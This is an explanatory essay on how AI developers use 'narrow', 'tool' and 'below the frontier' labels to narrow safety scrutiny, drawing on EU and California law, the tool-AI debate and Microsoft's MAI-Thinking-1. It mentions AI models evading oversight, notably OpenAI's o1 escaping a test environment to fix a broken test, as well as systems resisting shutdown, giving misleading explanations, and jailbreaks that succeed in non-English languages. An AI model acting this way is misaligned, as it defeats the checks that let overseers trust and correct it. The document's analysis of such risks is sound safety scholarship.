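# How AI developers use "narrow", "tool" and "not frontier" labels to place products outside safety scrutiny

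## What the labels mean and what they exempt a product from

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model for writing software, includes results from tests of how the model handles harmful requests in ordinary conversation. OpenAI wrote that it did not believe these tests were "reflective of real-world risk in the context of this coding-focused model".

AI developers fairly often describe a product as narrow, as a tool, as specific to one domain or as weaker than the leading models, and conclude that some safety check matters less for it or does not apply. The conclusion is sometimes right. A program that can only turn speech into text, for example, will not help anybody design a pathogen. But these labels can express four separate claims, and one of them can be true of a product while the other three are false. The claims are that the developer sells the product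 for one purpose (narrow purpose), that the product can do only one thing (narrow capability), that it acts only when and as a person directs it (low autonomy, or the tool framing), and that other models are stronger (below the frontier).

### Four claims and how to check them

Narrow purpose is the easiest claim to make, because the developer decides what the product is for. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The evidence for the claim is therefore mostly what the provider has written. If the manual covers only coding but the sales page offers help with contracts and medical letters, the claim is false. Customers' behavior is weaker evidence, since they can use a product in ways the provider never intended. The Act calls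 the predictable part of such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Some statements of purpose also contain a promise that outsiders can check. For example, OpenAI wrote that it would not itself deploy Codex-Max in any general-purpose chat application, and anyone can compare that with the products OpenAI sells.

Narrow capability concerns what a system can do, regardless of who sells it or why. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to training. Developers of a task-specific system choose a task and train the system to reproduce the known right answers in a set of examples. Developers of a general-purpose language model train it to fill in missing words across a huge body of text, and the model forms an internal representation that is useful for many tasks it wasn't trained to do. Fine-tuning, a further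 round of training on one task, adjusts the model without removing that representation, so Wang and colleagues still count a fine-tuned general model as general-purpose.

"Narrow AI" can mean narrow in purpose or narrow in capability, and a narrow purpose doesn't establish narrow capability. The evidence on capability comes from how the developer built the product and how it performs outside its advertised field. A strong result outside that field refutes the claim that the product's capabilities are narrow, while repeated failures only make the claim more likely, since the testers may have prompted it badly. Codex-Max looks broad on both counts. OpenAI built it on a model with training in mathematics, research, medicine and computer use, and it beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions.

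Calling a product a tool is usually a claim about its autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy and generality as separate dimensions of an AI agent, along with efficacy and goal complexity. For example, a self-driving taxi does one job with hardly any direction, while a plain chatbot will discuss almost anything but waits for each prompt. The two dimensions are still easy to confuse. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, as reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system moves from "restricted" to "partial" autonomy when it automates a range of tasks instead of one, which sounds more like generality.

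An agent's autonomy also depends largely on its settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes one example agent handling the same request, with the same underlying capability, at five levels of user involvement. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes rating every agent separately on what it is technically able to do alone and what its operator allows. A claim that a product is a tool normally describes what the operator allows. OpenAI's cloud coding agent, for instance, starts without network access, but a user can switch it on. Testing the claim would take logs of how often the agent stops to ask a person and what it does between those stops, both under the default settings and after a customer has loosened them. Skill benchmarks are not enough to test it. *Defining AI Agents* endorses measuring how much user involvement an agent requests.

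The "not frontier" label is relative to the leading models, so a model that led the field in spring may qualify by autumn without having changed. To support the claim, a developer needs dated results for its product and the leading models on the same tests, preferably with separate results for dangerous domains as well as an average. Even an accurate label doesn't establish how capable the product is in absolute terms. If the leading models reached a dangerous level of skill a year ago, a model one year behind them may have just reached it.

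### Training compute as a measure

Some laws replace that comparison with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. For many language models a rough formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes real examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹², or about 7.5×10²² operations. One with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to about 1.3×10²³. The Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³, so only the smaller model exceeds it. The EU presumes systemic risk at a threshold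 a hundred times higher, 10²⁵, which a model with 100 billion parameters would reach after about 17 trillion tokens.

The main appeal of this number is that providers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training ends. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and accepts estimates within a 30% margin. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the provider need not count the compute that went into the large model. A distilled model can therefore become quite capable while its official compute figure stays low.

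### What the checks consist of

Catastrophic-risk scrutiny means the tests, reports and safeguards that target mass-casualty harm, very large damage or loss of human control. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) name some risks that narrow systems do not carry: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. They add that a model acquires these capabilities in training, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application makes them visible. If they are right, a label that describes the application is poor evidence about the risk.

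Dangerous-capability tests measure how far a model could help someone cause such harm. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, altered them, introduced realistic mistakes and wrote questions about how to fix them. Twelve other experts then took the test to set a human baseline. A test like this works the same way whatever the product is for. The hard part is choosing what to test. For a task-specific system, the task determines what to test, but for a general model somebody has to pick the abilities that matter. Wang and colleagues warn that benchmark scores are often only weakly related to performance on real jobs.

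Developers report these results in a system card, a document that covers a model's safety tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and advises readers on how much weight to give the results. In its remark about conversation tests, for example, OpenAI discounted results from tests it had run and published itself.

The card is based on a safety framework, the developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Because the rating depends on capability, a narrow purpose should not exempt a model, and it did not exempt Codex-Max in biology, where OpenAI treated the model as High and applied the matching safeguards. Low autonomy can exempt a model from some safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex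 System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that a High cybersecurity rating calls for safeguards on the model's use inside the company only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long period without human direction. OpenAI also wrote that it had no robust test for that ability.

The labels can also exempt a product from legal duties. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's Senate Bill 53 attaches duties concerning "catastrophic risk" to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Many other places have no such law from which a product could be exempted. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab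 and colleagues mapped, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### High-risk uses and systemic risk

The EU AI Act has two categories with similar names, and people often mistake an exemption from one for an exemption from the other.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on its use. The category covers certain regulated products, safety components of those products, and systems with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring. A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs "a narrow procedural task". The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

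Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, whether a model poses "systemic risk" depends on the model itself, not on the seller's stated purpose. A model qualifies if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the text of the Act's Annex XIII on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy, access to tools and reach, and the law presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

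If a company builds a product on a leading general-purpose model and sells it to employers only to put job applications into a standard format, the product may well qualify for the narrow-task exemption. The developer of the underlying model must still meet every Article 55 duty. By contrast, a small model that can only score applicants is high-risk but falls far short of the systemic-risk category.

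Each claim, if true, reaches different checks:

| Claim | Can switch off | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | EU high-risk duties, if the stated use is off the list or a narrow procedural task; the weight a developer gives to some tests in a system card | EU duties on the underlying general-purpose model; capability triggers in safety frameworks |
| Narrow capability | All EU duties on general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk | EU high-risk duties for listed uses |
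| Low autonomy | Framework safeguards that depend on autonomy, such as OpenAI's for internal use | Nearly everything in EU law |
| Below the frontier | EU systemic-risk duties; California's frontier duties | Basic EU duties on general-purpose models; EU high-risk duties |

The "narrow" label can exempt a product from the most scrutiny, because only general-purpose models can be classed as carrying systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the approximate threshold for a general-purpose model, which still falls outside the category if transcription is all it does competently. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The "tool" label makes very little difference in EU law, because AI agents are not a separate category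 and the Commission considers the existing definitions of system and model sufficient to cover them. Providers of general-purpose models below the frontier must still draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out.

Different start dates add to the confusion. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. It does not affect the systemic-risk duties, which have applied since August 2025.

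People disagree about whether a product's purpose should count at all. Wang and colleagues want rules to target uses and impacts because they consider compute and model size poor proxies for harms as different as a biased loan decision and an unsuitable children's story. That seems right for loans, but it helps much less with weapons, where the person seeking help chooses the use, whatever the seller intended.

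### What each kind of evidence can show

Company statements and filings show how a developer frames a product for customers, investors or regulators, but they reveal little about the product itself. Lobbying papers show what a company asked for, not whether lawmakers acted on it. Legal texts set the scope of a duty but leave some room for interpretation, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. Experiments show what a model can do under test conditions and may miss abilities that nobody tried to test for. Usage data show what people do with a product, but the developer usually collects them and sorts them into its own categories, and a single catastrophic misuse would barely change the averages.

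None of these labels shows on its own why a developer chose it. A developer may call a product narrow because its engineers built it for one job or because the word exempts it from a test, and the published sentence would read the same either way. A specific label isn't suspicious in itself, either. *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025), written for the American advocacy groups EPIC and CFA, calls for more exact terms. It argues that when companies call everything from spam filters to chatbots "AI", every bill looks like a referendum on technological progress, and targeted rules fail.

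In a February 2026 document, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, another "coding-focused" model, as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. But in the same document, OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous part of its framework in the way that requires fewer internal safeguards.

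## The argument that a narrow system is safe, and the replies to it

The belief that a limited AI system is a safe one is older than today's coding agents, and some of the people who argued for it took AI catastrophe seriously. Applied to a product, the best case for skipping catastrophic-risk scrutiny goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system can contribute to a catastrophe only if it has broad capabilities, acts independently, or both.
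2. This product has neither broad capabilities nor independence.
3. It therefore can't contribute to a catastrophe.
4. Looking for a risk that a product can't pose wastes money and skilled people's time.
5. So developers and regulators should leave the product out.

The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute a premise. Its conditions are also harder to meet than they look, because the product has to lack both breadth and independence. A coding agent that works alone for hours doesn't qualify just because it only writes code. A company that relies on a single label needs the stronger premise that a catastrophe requires both breadth and independence.

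The argument is plainly right for some products. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so the intelligence of the model inside doesn't affect the system's safety. But most products that developers call "narrow" or "tools" produce free text or code, and the argument's premises need more support for those products.

### Calculating without acting

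Holden Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known case for building AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making superhuman AI safe. He objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent pursuing a goal. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

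In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all existing software. He saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, since nothing in its instructions directs it to bring A about.

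Karnofsky also answered some objections. One was that a powerful AI would have to rewrite itself and so become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Another was that the AI would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend that its users collect more. Some people had also told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to win a race for power. He thought such a person would ignore safety theory too, and that the remedy was security against unsafe launches.

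Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered for the institute. He doubted that users could examine a tool's output well enough for their approval to be much of a safeguard. Even a route planner can't try every route, and on harder problems a program searches only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so its answer depends on its shortcuts as well as its goal. Explaining the answer is also hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could reward the program for explanations that lead users to good outcomes, but a false explanation might earn the highest reward.

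Karnofsky replied in a comment that the program would print its plan and answer questions about the consequences. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. He applied this procedure to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's predictions combine a huge number of programs whose internal representations nobody can interpret, so users would not know what the plan was about.

 

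Human approval protects people only where reviewers can judge the output, and it matters most where mistakes are serious.

Karnofsky's proposal also gives only limited support to product labels. His "tool-AGI" was an artificial general intelligence, so his argument is about how independently a system acts and doesn't support claims based on narrowness. He called tools "dangerous", though much safer than agents, and he liked them partly because people could experiment with them before trusting them. He was arguing for a safer way to test powerful AI, so a developer can't use his argument to justify skipping the tests.

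In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) compared tools with three other designs. Oracles answer questions, genies carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns pursue long-range aims on their own. According to Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), each type can more or less imitate the others, and their ranking by safety is less obvious than it looks. For example, a user can ask an oracle what a sovereign would do next, and a short script can then carry out that action. Bostrom also saw an advantage in building an explicit agent, because doing so can make a system more predictable and transparent.

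Grace distinguishes whether a system pursues goals from how much control people have while it runs, which the word "tool" conflates. She imagines a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular books all day, with no goal and no supervisor. Companies that call a product a tool are usually claiming that people supervise it, and evidence that the product has no goals of its own wouldn't show that.

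### Many narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Eric Drexler, 2019) makes the best case for narrowness. Drexler observes that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. AI can increasingly develop new services too, and that work can also be divided into separate tasks. A large enough collection of services could therefore do whatever people hoped to get from one superhuman agent, which leaves little practical reason to build the agent.

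Drexler's main example is translation. A very good translator might draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its task starts with one text and ends with another. If developers optimize the system for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation only on translating. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behavior. This is a serious argument in favor of products that put a general model to one narrow use, and against treating broad knowledge as dangerous in itself.

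Drexler favors stable, single-purpose products partly because developers can test them extensively before release, and he doesn't propose skipping those tests. He also lists ways to constrain the products, such as limiting what information they receive and what they retain between tasks. He calls his model "comprehensive AI services" and says "comprehensive" means effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He writes that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm, and that interactions among services might produce agent-like behavior nobody designed.

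Any regime that exempts products one at a time can miss the risks of combining them. Suppose one company sells a service that finds flaws in software, another sells a service that writes code, and a third sells a service that runs programs on remote machines. A customer connects them with a coordinator that passes each result to the next service. All three suppliers can truthfully call their products narrow, yet the combination can find a flaw, write an attack and launch it. If each supplier has an exemption, probably nobody has tested the combination.

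### Why tools turn into agents

The premise that a product lacks independence may be true at launch and false a year later. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains why with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the human takes, and s is how many times faster the AI becomes. However large s gets, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast.

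The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes an hour, with 50 minutes for the AI's work and 10 for a human check. Dropping the check makes the job 1.2 times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its work takes 5 minutes and the check still takes 10, so dropping the check makes the job three times as fast.

Customers also push developers toward systems that act on their own, since they generally want a task done more than they want advice on how to do it. The human may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some of them as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

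Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can select the data it learns from, run experiments and decide how long to compute. It can also refrain from acting where action doesn't help, so given enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. Bostrom had warned that a tool starts to find dangerously creative plans once its abilities are high enough. Gwern argues that developers may have to permit that creativity before a system can reach those abilities. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that if a user asks a planner to make the best use of all available resources, the planner is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to let it act.

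Drexler disagrees about the incentives, at least for strategic decisions. He accepts that speed can push people to hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields. But he sees little reason to give up control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice. Both could be right, but most commercial products do quick, repetitive work, where Gwern's argument is stronger. In software, developers did go on to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, attributes this to business sense and user demand. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

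This change is not inevitable, and Gwern lists regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that can slow it. Still, a claim of low autonomy describes a product only on a particular date, and the seller has a continuing reason to make the product more autonomous.

### Danger within one domain

Most of this debate concerned loss of control rather than misuse. In misuse, a person supplies the aim, the planning and whatever skills the software lacks, so the software doesn't have to be broad or independent. It only has to be good at a step the person can't manage alone. Karnofsky's tool, which displays the best plan and waits, would be very useful to such a person. According to Grace's guide, people could misuse an oracle even if it worked exactly as intended.

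A narrow system's safety depends more on which domain it covers than on how many. Bostrom's example of a narrow superhuman oracle is the pocket calculator, which raises no safety concerns. A model whose only skill was making pathogens more contagious would be narrower than any chatbot and far more dangerous. The safety of a "domain-specific superintelligence" of the kind Microsoft has promoted would likewise depend on its domain.

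The premise that catastrophe requires breadth or independence therefore fails for misuse, but it is more plausible for loss of control. A program that has no network access, keeps no memory between tasks and cannot run code has fewer ways to escape supervision or gather resources. These limits reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because the program could still mislead the people who read its answers.

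### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails. They therefore want the main defenses outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

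A developer could cite the argument that safety depends on context to support an exemption, since a harmless context should then be enough. That works for the hot dog classifier, because its developer controls the whole context. When customers can type whatever they like, they control most of the context, and the product's stated purpose is a poor guide to what they will do. A request for a program that scans a network looks the same whether it comes from an administrator or an intruder. The argument therefore gives about as much reason to doubt a narrow-purpose label as to doubt tests of the model.

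Narayanan and Kapoor still support testing. They want red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to give early warning of what real attackers can do, and they want outsiders to lead it. They think a developer is better off not finding out that its model can automate hacking, because it may have no way to prevent this and would have to admit to knowingly releasing such a model. A "narrow" label can give the developer a respectable reason not to look, although this incentive doesn't prove that any particular developer acted on it.

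One of their examples is less convincing now. They played down AI's help to bioterrorists because the information was already online and the hard part was the laboratory work. Codex-Max beat the median expert on the virology test, which covers that laboratory work, although a good score doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, because the help someone can get depends on what the model can provide as well as on who has access to the deployed system and what obstacles they face.

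### What scrutiny costs

Scope has to end somewhere, and nobody should run a pathogen test on a spam filter. Tests take up experts who could be examining something riskier, and safeguards that operate without context block innocent requests. A test is worth running, roughly, when

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the product could add to a catastrophe, q is the chance that the test would lead someone to prevent it, L is the damage and c is the cost of the test. With damage of $10 billion, a one-in-ten chance of prevention and a test that costs $1 million, p has to exceed one in a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative. A transcription program would fall well below that line, while a free-text product built on a leading model might not.

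Narayanan and Kapoor would count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. This is sensible, but if every developer compares its product with a rival's slightly weaker one, each addition looks small while the total keeps growing. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do without AI, would reveal the growth.

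Developers can also avoid much of the cost of testing without an exemption. A company that has already tested the underlying model can reuse the results for each product and test only what it changed.

### What a sound exemption would have to show

On capability, the developer would have to show that the product can't give serious help in any dangerous domain, including the one it serves. It could do this by restricting the outputs so tightly that the model's abilities don't matter, as with the hot dog classifier. Otherwise, it would need results from skilled testers who tried to draw out dangerous abilities with the product's filters and instructions removed.

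A developer who claims that a product has low autonomy needs to list everything it can do without approval and show that reviewers catch serious errors. The developer could test the reviewers by planting such errors in a sample of outputs and counting how many they catch. If they approve 95 out of 100 flawed outputs, the product is operating autonomously for most practical purposes.

Many limits last only as long as users can't remove them, so the developer should say who can use the product, whether they can download or retrain the model, and which other services they can easily connect to it. If people can download the model, the exemption has to be justified for whatever they could plausibly turn it into. If the model stays on the developer's servers, monitoring can help because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a developer can learn more from an account's history of hundreds of queries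 than from any single request.

The exemption should list the changes that would end it, such as a new underlying model, network access, longer unsupervised runs or a release to a wider group of customers. The developer would repeat the relevant checks before making any of these changes. The exemption should also have an expiry date, because the services that customers can connect to a product keep improving even when the product stays the same.

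## What companies tell the public, investors and sector regulators

Developers rarely support a label with evidence of that kind. Most labels appear in essays, speeches, sales pages and letters, and a company may use different ones for different readers. Microsoft is the most useful recent case because it promised narrow systems in an essay and then published a good deal about the model it built.

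### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

In November 2025 Microsoft formed a team to build what it calls humanist superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, set out the plan in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that the project "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because Microsoft envisages "a more focused series of domain specific superintelligences". He uses "alignment" to mean making a system care enough about people not to harm them, and "containment" to mean securing and controlling it.

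The claim is fairly modest as worded. Suleyman did not ask for an exemption from any test or law, and he wrote that accountability and oversight "are to be welcomed". Elsewhere in the essay he went much further, promising the benefits of science "without the 'uncontrollable risks' part" and an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box". Near the end he only hoped that narrow domains and limits on autonomy could avoid some of the risks. He offered no experiment or technical argument for any version of the claim.

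Suleyman also admitted that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could say how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. He was writing about systems that keep improving themselves, and he presented Microsoft's plan as an alternative to them. The plan's safety therefore depends heavily on its systems staying limited.

The essay's examples make that doubtful. Two of the three applications Suleyman listed, medicine and clean energy, are recognizable domains. The other is "an AI companion for everyone", which would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and would adapt lessons to every student. A companion that can help with whatever is on a person's mind is broad in purpose and capability.

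Even the medical example Suleyman cited, MAI-DxO, is less narrow than it sounds. The system solved 85% of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20% for human doctors. But it works by coordinating other models, and Microsoft got its best result by running it on OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model.

Suleyman's emphasis was somewhat different when he spoke to journalists. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), published the same day as the essay, he spoke of building safer, more human-centered frontier models. He also told Business Insider that Microsoft had to "train frontier models of all scales", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. A company can both train a leading general model and sell specialized versions of it, but those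 versions inherit the general model's risks.

Nothing in the coverage suggests that Microsoft chose the label to avoid safety tests. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, considered Suleyman's concern genuine because Suleyman had voiced it long before ChatGPT. Suleyman told him that people would have to give up some capability to stay in control. Albergotti also thought the plan made business sense, because Microsoft's corporate customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. Fortune (2025) read the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Meta.

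### What Microsoft built

At its developer conference in June 2026, Microsoft announced seven models. Some fit the essay's description well, such as MAI-Transcribe-1.5, which turns speech in 43 languages into text. But the company introduced MAI-Thinking-1 as "our text foundation model", according to the keynote transcript, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). The speaker cited its 97% score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as the key measure of "its general-purpose reasoning abilities". The speaker also said that Microsoft was building towards humanist superintelligence.

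Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes how engineers trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then merged them into a single model. This is nearly the opposite of building a series of separate domain-specific systems. To compare the model with its rivals, Microsoft paid people to judge answers to 1,276 tasks, some taken from the logs of its consumer chatbot, Copilot. The tasks included open questions, brainstorming, academic help, personal support and role-play.

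Neither sense of "narrow" fits Microsoft's own description of the model. Microsoft named a few target uses, mainly reasoning and software engineering, but the launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), advertises the model for a wide range of business tasks. In the post, Microsoft AI also hopes that the model's gains in mathematics will "generalize to other domains over time".

The formula for training compute gives a rough idea of the model's legal position. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success:

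6 × 34.7×10⁹ × 33.55×10¹² ≈ 7.0×10²⁴

This is about seventy times the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, but about 30% below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and far below California's threshold for a frontier model. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but it would have to add about 3×10²⁴ operations for the model to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

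### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* says the company built the model "according to Humanist Superintelligence principles". It gives no results from dangerous-capability tests and refers readers to the technical report for safety information. That report says structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift (how much a model helps someone cause harm) are "out of scope for this release".

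Microsoft did test other aspects of safety, running more than 2,170 adversarial scenarios over fifteen rounds. Its testers usually pressed the model for five to ten turns after its first answer. The company also tried about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards, and independent testers examined cyber misuse and the model's behavior in languages other than English. They found that the model reliably refused some requests in English but answered them in Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages, and Microsoft retrained it to close much of that gap.

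These tests mostly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. The most sophisticated group of jailbreaks, which adapt to the model's replies, still succeeded about a quarter of the time, roughly as often as they did against leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When a jailbreak succeeds, the danger depends a good deal on how much the model can help with, say, growing a pathogen, and these tests don't measure that.

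Microsoft's internal testing also left out agentic tool use, although agentic coding is one of the model's main selling points. The company therefore needs other evidence for its claim of low autonomy. The model card recommends "human-in-the-loop workflows", which describes how a customer might use the product. It also recommends coding workflows in which the model edits files, runs tests and recovers from its own mistakes.

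The tests are more likely missing because Microsoft placed MAI-Thinking-1 below the frontier than because it considered the model narrow. Its report doesn't link their absence to narrowness. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) reserves deeper assessments for models that show signs of frontier capability, to avoid burdening "less capable models". It also requires an initial screening of any model that falls under frontier laws, but MAI-Thinking-1 may not have fallen under them. Microsoft may have screened it anyway without publishing the results.

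The benchmarks partly support that classification. Microsoft wrote that the model "does not lead the field". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 46.0%, against 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 52.8%, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft AI describes the model more flatteringly to customers, calling it the "most cost-efficient frontier-class model in its tier" on its product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*.

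How far behind the frontier would a model have to be for its developer to skip these tests safely? METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has suggested an answer in a template for smaller developers. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* considers a model safe enough, at least as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it meets three conditions:

- Its general capabilities are behind a fixed frontier, such as that of early 2024.
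- It scores substantially lower than the leading models of that date, and lower than human experts, on cheap tests of the dangerous capabilities.
- It had no special training on chemical or biological data.

Without a fixed date, a developer whose models always trail the leading ones by six months would stay exempt forever. If the date were early 2024, MAI-Thinking-1 would not qualify for the exemption. It scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of March 2024, scored about 50%. A developer could argue for a later date, but would then need to show that the leading models of that date were safe.

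Microsoft first offered the model in a private preview and had opened a public preview by August 2026. It reports no dangerous-capability tests in the updated launch post. In the June keynote, Microsoft also told developers that they would be able to tune the weights of its models themselves, so a customer's version may behave differently from the one Microsoft tested.

Microsoft still has domain-specific projects. It is developing a "frontier model for health" with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, and has announced MAI Cyber 1 Flash, a cybersecurity model. Both projects are closer to what Suleyman's essay described. But offensive hacking is one of the five dangers that Microsoft's framework tracks, so a specialized cyber model may well need more testing than a general model of the same size.

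By September 2026 Microsoft had published a draft code of behavior for its models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), and invited public comment. Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it runs to 37 pages and should guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal, a technology magazine, the draft ranks human control above capability and autonomy, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

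A rule like that is useful for both general and narrow models, so it suits the models Microsoft now makes better than the promise of separate domains did. It is also easier to test, because an evaluator can give a model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule and count how often it stops. The code isn't evidence that MAI-Thinking-1 behaves this way, because Microsoft released the model before it published the draft.

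### Executives who called AI a tool

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that users had a great deal of control over it. This is probably the best-known use of the tool label, but Altman was answering a question about jobs, not trying to avoid regulation. At the same hearing he proposed a government agency to license the most capable models and asked for safety standards and independent audits.

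Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects. But they wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. They wrote that the risks of existing systems felt comparable to those of other internet technologies.

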